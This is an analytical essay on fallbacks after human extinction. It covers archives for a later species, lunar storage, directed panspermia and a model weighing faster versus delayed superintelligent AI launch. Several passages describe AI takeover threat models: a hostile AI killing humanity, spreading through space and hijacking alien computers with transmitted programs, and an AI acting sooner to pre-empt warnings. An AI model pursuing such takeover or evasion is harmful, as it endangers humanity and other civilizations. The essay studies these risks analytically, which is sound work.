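With r = 0.5, s = 0.6, v = 0.8 and a = 0.2, value without us is 0.38. Apart from the deaths themselves, the loss from extinction is therefore 0.62 instead of 1.

A message that raised s by one percentage point would add r × 0.01 × (v − a), or 0.003. If aliens would do nearly as well as the new species (a = 0.7), the message would add only 0.0005. It would also add little if the new species were almost certain to survive anyway, and nothing if r were zero. So a message is most useful when it is likely to have readers, those readers are in danger, and nobody else would make good use of their part of space.

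The value of v is largely a guess. Wiblin says it isn't obvious whether humans are better or worse than what evolution would have produced from lizards. Christiano would prefer that we do the job ourselves, but he would feel pretty happy about the lizards and is more inclined to let them take over than to run a significant risk of extinction. Someone strongly partial to humans would put v much lower.

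In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz take seriously the possibility that a future with humanity would be worse than one without it, but they conclude that preventing extinction is good in expectation. If the future would go well without humanity, preventing extinction would do less good, and a message or an artificial successor could add less.

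### Christiano's estimate

By Christiano's estimate, a $10 million message would make extinctions not caused by AI about 1/300 less bad. In the later interview, Wiblin recalls a figure of one percentage point for how much a careful message might improve the new species' odds of survival. One percentage point is 1/100, so everything else that has to go right must come to about a third. The following split is only an illustration, but it produces the right total:

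- The catastrophe spares enough animals: 0.8.
- A technological species evolves from them in time: 0.7.
- It finds and understands the message early enough: 0.6.
- The message raises its chance of survival by 0.01.

The product is 0.0034, or about 1/300, if the new species' future would be worth as much as ours. This result depends heavily on two of the numbers. If the last step to intelligence takes 10 billion years on average, the 0.7 falls to 0.06. The message might also help ten times as much as Christiano supposed, or a tenth as much.

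| Chance that a technological species evolves | Message adds 0.1 points | Message adds 1 point | Message adds 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1/3,000 | 1/300 | 1/30 |
| 0.06 | 1/35,000 | 1/3,500 | 1/350 |

The best result in the table is more than a thousand times the worst, and nobody has good evidence for choosing between them. Christiano gives a reason to lower the first factor. He suspects that if we went extinct now, we would take most of Earth's ecosystem with us, except perhaps through a brutal collapse of civilization or some kinds of bioterrorism. Lowering that factor from 0.8 to 0.2 would divide every figure in the table by four.

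The message could also do harm. Christiano thinks that detailed instructions from a more advanced civilization could greatly affect which technologies the readers developed. He and Wiblin would send the game theory of deterrence and plans for an excellent windmill instead of weapon designs. But a sender who knows little about the readers can't easily predict which harmless-looking facts would help them build something dangerous. Carnot's work on steam engines, for example, is part of the science behind the jet bomber.

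After talking to people about storage and landmarks, Christiano considered $100 million a more realistic cost than $10 million, which makes the project ten times less cost-effective. He says he had thought about the problem for "some hours", and that any workable way of reducing the risk from AI would probably be a better investment. As a fairly cheap next step, he suggests checking whether a suitable landmark is possible, then spending a few months on the rest of the plan before anyone pays for the whole project.

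### Getting a reader's attention

Christiano expected that making a lasting landmark would be easy, but found that almost nothing works. Over hundreds of millions of years, today's surface gets buried or worn away, so even a huge, hard rock in an odd place would probably disappear. Making a small object that lasts is much easier than marking the Earth in a way that another civilization will notice.

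When Wiblin and Harris published the interview, the leading proposal was Jan Kulveit's suggestion to use a very large magnetic anomaly in Russia. A civilization could discover it early, and tectonic movements are unlikely to shift it. People could alter the structure or bury messages at obvious points within it. They could also bury thousands of messages in different places, each with a map to all the others, so a reader would need to find only one. The maps would have to account for continental drift.

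The readers wouldn't know any human language. Wiblin mentions the warnings that experts designed for nuclear waste sites, which include the phrase "is not a place of honor". He thinks any later civilization would mistake them for religion and start digging. Christiano replies that a sign has only a few words, whereas an archive could have a hundred million. It could list 10,000 concepts, with a hundred pictures, a hundred sentences and a hundred attempted definitions for each. Scholars who found it would presumably set aside their other work to study it.

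Pictures can explain a steam engine more easily than they can explain what people care about. In *Showing Off to the Universe*, Wolfram argues that sophisticated computation is everywhere in nature, so demonstrating our cleverness wouldn't convey what is special about us. Our goals and the details of our history would, but they are hard to communicate. This is a bigger problem for an archive meant to pass on human values than for a warning about viruses.

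### An archive on the Moon

Turchin and Denkenberger favor storing an archive on the Moon, which has no weather or plate tectonics. The main danger there is meteorites. They expect information in underground bunkers on Earth to last about a million years. That would be long enough if some humans survived and had to rebuild in around 10,000 years, but an archive for a different species would have to last about 100 million years.

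Tiny meteorites wear away less than a millimetre of surface per million years, or a few centimetres in 100 million. Larger ones are more dangerous. A meteorite weighing about a kilogram should hit any given 10-by-10-metre square roughly once every 25 million years, with the energy of about 100 kilograms of TNT. An archive left on the surface would probably not last, but one buried several metres down should survive such hits.

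There are several ways to store the data:

- M-disks are glass-coated Blu-ray disks that hold 100 gigabytes and cost about $20. Their makers claim a life of 1,000 years, and the finder would need to build a drive to read them.
- Rosetta disks carry tens of thousands of pages of tiny engraved text, which anyone with a microscope can read. Custom versions started at $25,000.
- Tungsten patterns in silicon nitride could last a million years at room temperature according to heat tests, and perhaps vastly longer. A DVD-sized disk would hold around 100 gigabytes.
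- Quartz glass engraved by laser could, its inventors claimed, hold 360 terabytes in a piece the size of a coin for 13 billion years. They had only recorded a short text.

Turchin and Denkenberger think 100 gigabytes is the minimum for a useful archive. It would include languages, books, videos, scientific data and an account of how humanity died out, possibly with a news feed recorded until the end.

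Biological samples are much harder to preserve. For a sample to age no more in 100 million years than it would in one minute at body temperature, its chemistry has to run about 50 trillion times more slowly. Liquid nitrogen, at 77 kelvin, would be cold enough. The ground near the lunar poles is typically about 100 kelvin, which is too warm. Of the two craters Turchin and Denkenberger favor, Shackleton is also too warm, at 88 to 90 kelvin, but Hermite is cold enough, at 26 kelvin. Cold doesn't stop radioactive decay, though, so the natural potassium in the tissue would keep damaging its DNA.

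They also want a marker on the Moon that astronomers can see from Earth. About ten craters could form an arrow, but a telescope with a one-metre mirror would only pick them out if each were about 500 metres across. Making a crater that size would take a nuclear weapon or a projectile of many thousands of tons. Cheaper markers include lines of stones, strips of reflective foil and walls that cast long shadows at sunset. Craters 10 metres wide would also be cheap, and a square kilometre of them could encode 10,000 bits, about half a page of text, but probably nobody would notice them until spacecraft returned to the Moon.

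This delay matters because a warning is useful only if it arrives before the danger. Humans built nuclear weapons in 1945 but didn't walk on the Moon until 1969. If the next species followed the same order, it would find a warning about nuclear war at the bottom of a polar crater decades too late. Turchin and Denkenberger would therefore put the most urgent advice on the Moon's near side in very large craters, for example as a pictogram against experimenting with new viruses.

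The cost of an archive depends on how well it is protected and marked. At 2018 prices, space for one small disk on an already planned lander cost about $20,000, but that doesn't include a marker that would lead anyone to look for it. A special lander with a shield or a drill could easily cost $1 billion. A small colony, whose residents could dig much deeper and build large markers, would cost at least $10 billion.

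### Bringing humans back

The archive has two purposes. Its warning might save the next civilization, and its DNA might let that civilization recreate us. Turchin and Denkenberger regard this as a trade in which we send useful knowledge and the readers, perhaps out of gratitude, bring humanity back to life.

They compare the deal to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better if both cooperate but either can gain by cheating. The readers could keep the knowledge and ignore the request, and by then we would have no way to hold them to the deal. We would have to rely on their being generous or following something like the Golden Rule. The warning is justified even without the trade, since the knowledge is worth sending even if the readers do nothing in return.

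Humans may soon face a similar choice about Neanderthals, since researchers have recovered most of their DNA. Turchin and Denkenberger say that bringing Neanderthals back seems technically possible but that people currently consider it unethical. They think recreating humans could be ethical if the archive also restored human culture, so they would include long recordings of family life and child-rearing. Even so, the first children would grow up without human parents, raised by another species that had learned about childhood from recordings. Some might be glad to be alive, but they would also be subjects in an experiment whose success nobody could responsibly promise.

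A later species might not have enough information to try to recreate humans. A digital genome may not be enough to make a person, because it leaves out other structures in the cell and the chemical marks that help control genes. Frozen embryos would supply more, but the species would still need a womb or an artificial one. Turchin and Denkenberger also expect political protests against sending embryos into space.

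Commenters on *Plan E for AI Doom* object to the goal of reconstructing humanity through messages to aliens. One sees no positive value in it and worries that it could give a hostile AI humanlike creatures to torture. Another points out that altruistic aliens would already have far more efficient ways of creating happiness. On the total view this is probably right, since a few thousand recreated humans would add almost nothing to a flourishing civilization. This second objection is much weaker for someone partial to humans.

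### Radio warnings

No archive in the solar system would be safe from a hostile AI that could search the Moon. *Plan E for AI Doom* therefore recommends broadcasting a message instead of burying one, because an AI can stop new transmissions but can't catch radio waves that have already left. The message would describe who we were and what we cared about, in the hope that somebody kind would receive it.

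*Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create* proposes that we warn other civilizations by radio while we still control our transmitters. An AI that had taken over Earth might try to spread by sending them a program that would let it take control of their computers. We could tell them never to run or build anything on instructions from Earth until they were sure no hostile AI had sent it. The post suggests using existing equipment such as NASA's Deep Space Network, which would keep the cost low.

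It also suggests that the warning might influence the AI. If the warning made aliens harder to conquer, the AI would gain slightly less by taking over Earth. The senders could also ask aliens to treat an AI better if it had treated its creators well, which would give the AI a selfish reason to spare us. But an AI that expected the warning to make aliens more vigilant might act sooner.

Some people fear that any signal could attract aliens who would kill or enslave us, as Hawkins describes. According to the post, though, Earth's atmosphere has shown signs of life for hundreds of millions of years, so aliens able to harm us almost certainly know about life here already. But they may not know that Earth now has radio transmitters. If we later built a trustworthy AI, the warning could also lead aliens to distrust everything the AI sent.

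It would be very hard to find a civilization that the warning could help. The receivers would have to be advanced enough to detect it but still vulnerable to the AI, and a commenter on the post thinks a civilization might be in that position for only a couple of centuries. Signals also weaken with the square of the distance. If a 100-metre dish could just read our message from 1,000 light-years away, a dish in the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light-years away, would have to be 250 kilometres wide. Commenters on both posts asked language models what a real transmitter could achieve. One got an estimate that $10 million could send 100 gigabytes, assuming receivers the size of galaxies. Another got an estimate that the plan would need a large part of the world's power supply.

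Even a message that got through might give little notice. If the AI's probes left at the same time as the message and travelled at a fraction b of the speed of light, they would reach a civilization d light-years away d(1/b − 1) years after the warning. The post uses Andromeda as its example because its great distance lengthens the warning time. Andromeda would have about 280,000 years to prepare for probes travelling at 90 percent of the speed of light, but 250 years at 99.99 percent.

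A critic of *Plan E for AI Doom* expects an AI to use the Sun's energy to launch probes at close to the speed of light, only a few years after we send our signal. A civilization 1,000 light-years away would then receive the signal those few years plus about five weeks before the probes arrived.

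## Sending life to other planets

Unlike an archive or a radio signal, microbes sent to another planet don't need anyone to find and interpret them. If they survive and multiply, some of their descendants could eventually evolve minds, even if nobody remembers who sent the microbes.

In 1973 Francis Crick and Leslie Orgel suggested that life on Earth might have begun this way, with microorganisms sent on purpose by an early alien civilization. In *The Cosmic Significance of Directed Panspermia*, Sivula (2022) says it would be surprising if such an origin gave us reason to value our biosphere less.

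Later in the 1970s, Michael Mautner and Gregory Matloff proposed that humans themselves send life to other planets. They noted that the technology that makes this possible creates "a threat that may also make directed panspermia desirable". Mautner later defended what he calls biotic ethics. Brian Tomasik describes it as the view that the complex properties of cellular, DNA-based life are valuable for their own sake, which makes spreading such life a moral aim even if it never becomes conscious.

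### The voyage

In *Developing Ecospheres on Transiently Habitable Planets* (2016), the physicist Claudius Gros describes the Genesis project, which would send a small robotic craft with a database of genomes and a laboratory that could make microbes on arrival. Its targets would be planets that stay habitable for a few hundred million to about two billion years, which is probably too short for complex life to evolve unaided. Gros expects up to a few dozen such planets within 100 light-years.

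An array of lasers near Earth could push the craft up to speed, but there would be no lasers at the other end to slow it down. Gros (2017), in *Universal scaling relation for magnetic sails*, calculates how it could brake against the thin gas between the stars. The craft would unfold a huge loop of superconducting wire, whose magnetic field would turn back some of the protons in its path. If the field reflects every proton within an area A, the braking force is

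F = 2mnAv²

where m is the mass of a proton, n the number of protons per cubic metre and v the craft's speed. Speed enters twice because a faster craft meets more protons each second and also hits each one harder.

Faster protons are harder to turn, though, so a fast craft needs a stronger current and a heavier wire. Gros compares two missions:

| | Slow mission to Trappist-1 | Fast mission to Proxima Centauri |
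|---|---|---|
| Distance | 39.5 light-years | 4.2 light-years |
| Cruising speed | 1,000 km/s | 30,000 km/s |
| Radius of the loop | 47 km | 1,600 km |
| Total mass | 1.5 tons | 1,500 tons |
| Travel time | 12,000 years | 58 years |

His equations imply about 9,300 years of cruising and 4,700 of braking for the slow mission, so its total should be closer to 14,000 years. The difference hardly matters on the timescale of evolution. Braking would take so long because, by the same equations, the loop would at first reflect only about 0.005 milligrams of protons per second.

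Cosmic rays would bombard the electronics for all that time, and Gros thinks the circuits would have to repair themselves. Soryl and Sandberg (2025), in *To seed or not to seed*, consider a much simpler payload, described on the interstellar-flight site Centauri Dreams. It is a one-kilogram container of freeze-dried bacterial spores, in sheaths that block ultraviolet light and dissolve in water. The container could open by expanding as it warmed near a star, so it would need no electronics. When dried and frozen, the bacterium *Deinococcus radiodurans* survives a radiation dose that would take hundreds of millions of years to build up on Earth. The dose builds up much faster in deep space, but a ten-thousand-year trip would probably still be well within the limit.

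Another proposal is to put the microbes on comets that are leaving the solar system. Universe Today's *We Could Spread Life to the Milky Way With Comets* presents this as a way to avoid the cost and unreliability of spacecraft.

### From microbes to animals

The Genesis craft would stay in orbit and fire tiny capsules of microbes backwards, so they would slow down and fall to the surface. The craft could continue for centuries, adjusting the mix as conditions changed. Gros expects ecological disasters at first, such as runaway growth of algae, but thinks the ecosystem would stabilize within a few thousand years.

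The mix would include single-celled eukaryotes, which have the same complex type of cell as animals and plants. Evolution on Earth took roughly a billion years to produce modern bacteria and another billion to produce eukaryotes, so sending both would save a great deal of time.

Animals would also need oxygen. Photosynthesis produces it, but on Earth the rocks absorbed nearly all of it, leaving less than one part in 34 in the air today. Gros thinks a seeded planet could accumulate enough in 10 to 100 million years under the best conditions, but that most would take a few billion years, if they ever did. Many of the short-lived planets he wants to seed would be uninhabitable by then. Soryl and Sandberg suggest that genetic modification could speed up evolution about a thousandfold. The microbes would still have to produce enough oxygen to saturate the rocks.

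Some planets may already have oxygen. Small, dim stars called red dwarfs start out much brighter than they later become. The early heat can carry a planet's water high into its atmosphere, where the star's ultraviolet light splits it into hydrogen and oxygen. The hydrogen escapes, but most of the oxygen stays. In *Why planetary and exoplanetary protection differ* (2019), Gros argues that so much early oxygen could prevent life from beginning, partly because cells need about 13 times more energy to build their components when oxygen is present. If so, the galaxy may contain many planets where life could thrive but never starts, and these would be ideal targets.

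A seeded planet would take longer to produce minds than Earth would after a catastrophe that killed all humans but spared other animals, because animals would have to evolve on the seeded planet first.

### Is it life that matters, or minds?

Sivula builds an argument for seeding on the danger that humanity won't last:

1. Earth can support life for another 1 to 3.5 billion years, but life elsewhere in the galaxy could last much longer.
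2. Life is valuable in itself.
3. Life may be rare in our galaxy.
4. An existential catastrophe could end our chance to spread it.
5. Therefore, humanity has a duty to spread life to other solar systems, unless other considerations outweigh it.

To support the second premise, Sivula imagines the last person alive, who knows that all life on Earth will die painlessly after she does. With some effort she could save fragments of it, but she doesn't bother. Sivula expects most of us to think she acted wrongly, although no human is worse off. But many readers probably picture forests and birds. If she could have saved only a jar of bacteria that would never become anything else, her choice seems much less bad.

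The fourth premise matters because human extinction usually would not end life on Earth. A pandemic that killed every human would leave bacteria unharmed for perhaps another billion years, but it would remove the only species able to carry life to other planets. Sivula doubts that another species would evolve, build starships and want to use them to spread life.

One thriving colony of microbes would therefore be a success for someone who values all living things, but only a means of producing minds for someone who values only those. *does utilitarian longtermism imply directed panspermia*, an online post, argues in the latter terms that enough seeds could offset the chance that we destroy ourselves. Suppose we seeded 30 planets, each with a one in 1,000 chance of producing a civilization half as valuable as a good human future. This would raise f by about 0.015. If the chance of losing humanity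 is 50 percent and nothing else of value would follow, the project is worth as much as cutting that chance by 0.75 percentage points. If the odds per planet are one in a million, it is worth a thousandth as much.

Someone who values only humans gains almost nothing from seeding other planets with life. Sivula notes that such a person could reasonably call it a waste of resources while humanity is in danger.

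Sivula also argues from moral uncertainty. Extra life might always make the world better, might do so by ever smaller amounts, or might make no difference. Seeding does good on the first two views and only wastes some money on the third, so a person who is unsure which is right has reason to favor it. This argument omits the possibility that extra life makes the world worse, which Sivula later treats as the hardest problem for seeding.

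### The animals in between

Gary O'Brien develops this objection in *Directed Panspermia, Wild Animal Suffering, and the Ethics of World-Creation* (2021). He argues that a mission successful enough to produce sentient animals would probably have negative value. Wild animals on Earth suffer a huge amount, and he thinks natural selection predictably leads to such suffering and would do so again on a seeded planet.

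The philosopher Oscar Horta, whom Sivula cites, points out that most animals aren't large and die before adulthood. A trout lays 200 to 6,000 eggs in a season and a bullfrog 6,000 to 20,000. If a population stays the same size, each pair leaves on average two offspring that live to breed. The others die young, many from hunger, disease or predators.

Suppose a pair of frogs produces 1,000 young that live long enough to feel something and then die, and two that grow up and have good lives worth 1 each. The total is −8 if each short life is worth −0.01, but +1 if each is worth −0.001. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth, or how early in its development a tadpole can feel anything. Sivula therefore leaves open whether suffering outweighs happiness in nature, and adds that evolution might turn out differently on other planets.

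Centauri Dreams objects that all life involves suffering, and that we choose to live anyway. But the people who make that choice have already survived childhood, unlike a fish that starves a week after hatching.

A better reply is that a civilization might eventually make up for the suffering that came before it. Suppose a seeded planet has a 10 percent chance of producing animals, whose suffering over hundreds of millions of years would have a value of −1, and a 0.1 percent chance of also producing a civilization. The civilization would have to be worth at least 100 for the seeding to break even. On the total view, a civilization that filled a galaxy with good lives could be worth far more than that. One that never left its planet probably couldn't reach 100, and a cruel one would add to the loss.

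O'Brien also makes an argument that doesn't depend on adding up happiness and suffering. Drawing on the ethics of having children, he holds that creators have duties to the sentient beings they create, and that people who sent microbes to another planet could never fulfil those duties. Human parents can't look after their distant descendants either, but they normally leave behind other people who can. The first animals on a seeded planet would have no one to look after them.

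These objections count against starting new biospheres but not against leaving a message for a later species on Earth, because the wild animals here will exist either way.

### What decides the sign

Soryl and Sandberg assess seeding from two moral positions. Biocentrism holds that life is valuable in itself, so a living planet is better than a dead one, and more living planets are better still. Welfarism holds that only the well-being of sentient creatures counts. In *Sowing Seeds in the Cosmos*, Sandberg calls these the extremes, with most other views in between, and says he leans toward one and Soryl toward the other.

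On the biocentric view, seeding a planet is good if the microbes survive. On the welfarist view, a planet that never develops beyond microbes has no value, and one with sentient animals is good only if their happiness outweighs their suffering. Whether seeding is good or bad therefore depends on how much life matters apart from how it feels, whether sentience evolves, and how good the average sentient life is. Someone who gives some weight to both views also has to decide how much suffering the existence of life could justify.

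Soryl and Sandberg also estimate how much we lose by waiting. Because the expansion of the universe is accelerating, about three galaxies, together containing around a billion potentially habitable planets, move permanently out of our reach each year. This is a reason to hurry only if the average seeded planet would be good. The loss is also proportionally tiny, since billions of galaxies are still within reach and we would lose about 3,000 of them in a thousand years of delay.

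They recommend a temporary moratorium until we can predict the long-term results. Sandberg expects that small nations and rich individuals, as well as space powers, will be able to afford seeding very soon, so a moratorium would have to bind them too. Sivula also concludes that humanity should abstain for now, though he thinks the case for seeding would be robust if we became confident that life is rare, that seeding wouldn't endanger native life, and that suffering wouldn't dominate.

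### Life that is already there

The target planet might already have life, which our microbes could infect or outcompete. Sivula compares the danger to that posed by the rabbits and foxes people brought to Australia. If the native life would have evolved minds, seeding the planet could also reduce the value that would have existed without us.

Gros wants the craft to abort if it detects life from orbit, but accepts that sparse life would be hard to rule out, as it still is on Mars. He is less worried about replacing microbes, since nobody feels guilty about the bacteria they kill by brushing their teeth. He acknowledges, though, that alien microbes might have an evolutionary future we care about. He suggests that it could still be right to bring complex cells to a few planets with simple life if billions of others were left alone. But if simple life were that common, there would be no need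 to seed planets just to preserve life.

Choosing sterile targets would avoid the problem. Sivula mentions newly formed planets, where life hasn't had time to begin, and Gros's oxygen planets. But oxygen doesn't prove that a planet is sterile, because living things can also make it. In 2016 Gros advised against seeding planets with plenty of oxygen, because they might develop complex life by themselves. A craft that found oxygen would have to work out where it came from. The one-kilogram container, which is the cheapest mission, couldn't check, so it is the most likely to destroy native life by mistake.

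Once the microbes had spread, nobody could remove them. Gros likes that the craft needs no instructions after launch, because he doubts that any human institution would last long enough to supervise it. An AI on board would make the final decision about whether to seed a planet. Designers could still let it receive a cancellation signal, which would overtake a craft moving at 1/300 of the speed of light. They could also program it to seed a planet only if regular signals from Earth had stopped, purely as a fallback. Neither precaution would help if the senders died out before learning that they had made a mistake.

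According to Sivula, the philosopher Tony Milligan would permit seeding if we knew that the bacteria posed no significant threat. He treats the required certainty as a matter of degree, so we could accept less of it if the danger to humanity increased. That is reasonable for the risk to native life, because a greater need can justify taking a greater risk. It doesn't answer the objection about suffering, because the danger to humanity doesn't affect how good or bad the animals' lives would be.

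## When a fallback would favour faster development

Developing advanced AI as a fallback might endanger people on Earth, unlike sending microbes to another planet, because an AI capable of succeeding us may also be capable of killing us. If it did kill us, there would at least be a successor, whereas a pandemic or a nuclear war would leave only whatever evolved or arrived later. Someone who expects humanity to die out anyway might therefore want to build the AI quickly, while there are still people to build it.

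The case for hurrying depends on the successor's value, how much safer the AI would become if its developers took longer, and how likely we are to die of something else in the meantime.

### Hurrying or waiting

Suppose a civilization can launch a superintelligent AI, one that far surpasses humans in nearly every field, either now or in T years. Five other quantities matter:

- a is the chance that a launch now goes well, which gives humanity a good future worth 1.
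- b is the chance that a launch after T years goes well. It is higher than a because safety research continues during the wait.
- v is the value of the future if the launch goes badly and the AI takes over.
- h is the background risk, the yearly chance of extinction from causes other than AI.
- u is the value without us, which is what remains if one of those causes kills us before the launch.

The earlier formula used f for the average value of whatever follows humanity. Here v and u are separate, because the timing affects which of them we are likely to get. The chance of surviving the wait is s = e^(−hT), so

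Value of hurrying = a + (1 − a)v

Value of waiting = s[b + (1 − b)v] + (1 − s)u

Suppose a is 0.5, b is 0.7, T is 20 years and u is zero. With a background risk of 1 percent a year, we have an 82 percent chance of surviving the wait. If the AI's future would be worthless, hurrying is worth 0.5 and waiting 0.57, so we should wait. If its future would be worth 0.5, hurrying is worth 0.75 and waiting 0.70, so a good enough fallback can justify hurrying.

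The table shows how much the AI's future has to be worth before hurrying is better. The first column of results uses the numbers above, and each of the others changes one of them.

| Background risk per year | b = 0.7, u = 0 | Waiting helps less (b = 0.6) | Waiting helps more (b = 0.9) | Other life would do fairly well (u = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| 1% | 0.29 | −0.05 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
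| 2% | −0.10 | −0.42 | 0.24 | 0.23 |

If the risk of extinction is 0.1 percent a year, hurrying is better only if the AI successors would be nearly as good as we are. At 2 percent, the threshold in the first column is below zero, so hurrying is better even if the AI is worthless. In that case, the reason to hurry is the one in three chance that we would die while we waited, rather than the value of the fallback.

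The fallback changes the decision only between these extremes. If v is zero, hurrying is better once the background risk exceeds 1.7 percent a year. If v is 0.25, which corresponds to Christiano's rough guess about unaligned AI, the threshold falls to 1.1 percent. So if someone accepts that guess and the other numbers, the fallback should change her decision only if she thinks the background risk is between 1.1 and 1.7 percent a year.

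We can rearrange the two formulas to see why v matters. Waiting is better if

(b − a)(1 − v) > (1 − s)[b + (1 − b)v − u]

The left side is the benefit of waiting, which comes from making a takeover less likely. The right side is the loss from waiting, which comes from exposing us to other disasters before the launch. A better successor reduces the benefit because a takeover would be less bad, and increases the loss because the launch would be more valuable on average.

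The model leaves out some things that favor waiting. It assumes that a successful launch ends all background risk, which even a well-behaved AI might not do. It also assumes that v is the same now as in 20 years, although safety research would probably improve the successors too. If the background risk is 1 percent and v is 0.4, hurrying is better, but waiting becomes better if the extra 20 years would raise v to just above 0.52. An advocate of haste therefore has to believe that a rushed successor would be good and that a careful one wouldn't be much better.

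### How high is the background risk?

All these inputs are illustrative, and h makes the most difference in the table. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) uses 0.1 percent a year as an example. We can also convert older estimates of humanity's chances into yearly rates if we assume the risk is the same every year.

| Estimate | Risk per year | Value of v above which hurrying is better |
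|---|---|---|
| Leslie: 30 percent chance of extinction in five centuries | 0.07% | 0.93 |
| Binder: assumption for a worked example | 0.1% | 0.90 |
| Bostrom (2009): at least 25 percent chance of existential disaster this century | 0.29% or more | 0.74 or less |
| Rees: at best even odds that our civilization survives this century | 0.69% or more | 0.46 or less |

Rees's figure is too high for this purpose because it isn't limited to extinction. The estimates by Leslie, Bostrom and Rees also cover danger from all sources, but h should include only dangers other than AI. If half of Bostrom's 25 percent came from AI, h would be about 0.14 percent and the threshold would be 0.86.

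People can easily make this mistake in the other direction too. Suppose a pessimist thinks we have a 2 percent chance of extinction every year, and that three quarters of it comes from AI. If she sets h to the full 2 percent, she will conclude that even a worthless successor justifies haste. But hurrying doesn't save us from AI, and the model already includes that danger in a and b. Her h should be 0.5 percent, and the successor then has to be worth more than 0.58 to justify haste. The possibility that a reckless competitor launches an AI while we wait doesn't belong in h either. It is a reason to think waiting would raise b by less.

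In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) thinks the yearly risk of extinction is currently quite low but expects it to rise markedly in the near term, partly because of AI that falls short of superintelligence and partly because of other advances, such as those in biotechnology and autonomous drones. Only the average yearly risk over the wait matters in the model. If the risk rose steadily from 0.1 to 1.9 percent over 20 years, we would be as likely to survive as with a constant 1 percent.

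Whether the dangers of weaker AI count towards h depends on which AI development the wait would stop. If developers only held back superintelligence, a terrorist could still use existing systems to design a virus, so that danger counts. If they also stopped improving weaker systems, some of the expected rise in danger would not happen. A planner can't use the dangers of AI progress as a reason to hurry if a pause would also reduce them.

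Sometimes danger depends mainly on how advanced technology is. Bostrom cites a 2020 model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, in which humanity may be advanced enough to build doomsday weapons but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. Faster growth could then be safer in the long run, because we would spend fewer years at that stage. This reason to hurry is unrelated to successors, and it is much less convincing for a danger that we face once, at launch, and can reduce by preparing.

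### When a takeover is worse than extinction

If a pandemic killed every human, the future would still have the value without us, u. An AI that killed every human and then spread through space, like the one in Soares's parable, might also prevent or destroy every other civilization within its reach. If it did so and had no experiences, the future would be worth nothing. With u at 0.3, such a takeover would be worse than the pandemic by 0.3, not counting the deaths.

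This greatly weakens the case for rushing to build a doubtful successor. At a background risk of 2 percent a year, rushing to build a worthless AI is better in the model only if very little of value would arise without us. If u is even 0.1, waiting is better, because although we are as likely to die while we wait as before, dying would no longer be the worst outcome.

Humans might also take space that aliens would otherwise have used. But humans could decide to leave them room, while an AI that wanted as many paperclips as possible would have no reason to. The value of 1 for a good human future is also meant to include what happens to everyone else.

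Not every hostile AI would expand. One that killed us and then broke down for lack of spare parts might leave enough animals for intelligence to evolve again, in which case v would be close to u. The AI that would do the most damage to other life is one that could run a civilization without us, which a fallback must also be able to do. Anyone who argues for faster development therefore has to be fairly confident about what the AI would do with its power, as well as whether it could survive.

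Other fallbacks can be a reason to wait. If we buried a message that helped a later species survive, u would rise, so we would lose less by dying before the launch. With a background risk of 1 percent, raising u from zero to 0.3 raises the minimum value an AI future needs from 0.29 to 0.50. No message is likely to raise u that much, but any increase favours waiting.

If v is negative, the prospect of a successor is a reason to take longer. Suppose 95 percent of possible takeovers would produce a future worth 0.4 and the other 5 percent a future full of suffering, worth −10. Then v is the average, 0.38 − 0.5 = −0.12. At a background risk of 1 percent, someone who ignored the terrible cases would hurry, since 0.4 is above the threshold of 0.29, but someone who included them would wait, even at a background risk of 2 percent. If v were below −1, launching the AI at even odds would have an expected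 value below zero, which is worse than certain extinction followed by nothing.

### How long to wait

A civilization needn't choose between launching now and launching in exactly 20 years. Binder's model finds the best moment to launch, on the assumption that a future is worth 1 if humanity survives and nothing otherwise. Let p be the chance that a launch causes extinction, and suppose safety research cuts it by a share g every year. Another year of waiting then gains about gp by making the launch safer, and loses about h(1 − p) because we might die before it. At first the gain is larger. We should launch when the two are equal, which happens when

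p = h/(h + g)

If research removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year and the background risk is 0.1 percent, the highest acceptable risk from AI is about 1 percent. Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

Binder doesn't consider successors, but we can add them. If a failed launch leaves v and extinction from another cause leaves u, the best moment comes when

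p = h(1 − u)/[(h + g)(1 − v)]

The next table assumes that the AI risk starts at 50 percent, that research cuts it by 10 percent a year, and that u is zero.

| Value of a takeover (v) | Acceptable AI risk if h = 0.1% | Years to wait | Acceptable AI risk if h = 1% | Years to wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 39 | 9% | 17 |
| 0.25 | 1.3% | 36 | 12% | 14 |
| 0.5 | 2.0% | 32 | 18% | 10 |
| 0.9 | 9.9% | 16 | 91% | 0 |

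A fallback worth 0.25 shortens the best wait by only about three years, and one worth 0.5 by about seven. The background risk doesn't affect these differences as long as some waiting is still worthwhile. An immediate launch at even odds would be justified only if the successors were extremely good or the background risk were very high.

If u equals v, the two cancel, and nobody has reason to hurry for the sake of artificial successors, because extinction from another cause would leave just as much value. A fallback AI is a reason to launch sooner only if its future would be better than what would follow without it.

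In Binder's model, humanity should eventually launch the AI, however dangerous it is, if the background risk never falls below some fixed level above zero. Without a launch, extinction is eventually certain, so any chance of escaping it is better than none. But people might reduce the background risk in other ways, such as with better vaccines or fewer nuclear weapons. If that risk kept falling towards zero, they could wait much longer to launch.

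Binder also points out that a government has its own background risk, because a war could destroy it without destroying humanity, and that it may care mostly about its own survival. Such a government, facing a 1 percent chance of destruction each year, would accept a 9 percent risk from AI, while the best limit for humanity might be 1 percent. A new safety technique that cut the AI risk from 20 to 5 percent could then do harm, because the government would now launch when humanity would still do better to wait.

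### Superintelligence as a good neighbor

Bostrom's draft paper *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* gives a different reason to care whether superintelligence comes from Earth. The "cosmic host" is whatever being or group of beings has the most say over the cosmos as a whole. It could consist of advanced alien civilizations, superintelligent AIs, gods, or whoever is running our simulation, if we live in one. Bostrom thinks such a host probably exists. An infinite universe, for example, would contain infinitely many civilizations far more advanced than ours.

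The host may have norms, as countries do, and we might have moral and prudential reasons to respect them. Bostrom compares us to a guest who should follow the rules of the house, even if they seem odd. But the host may be unable to reach our part of the universe. Humans don't know its norms and can affect little beyond one planet, whereas a superintelligence could work out the norms and act on them over a much larger region. The host might therefore want us to build one, provided that having it here would be better than having none.

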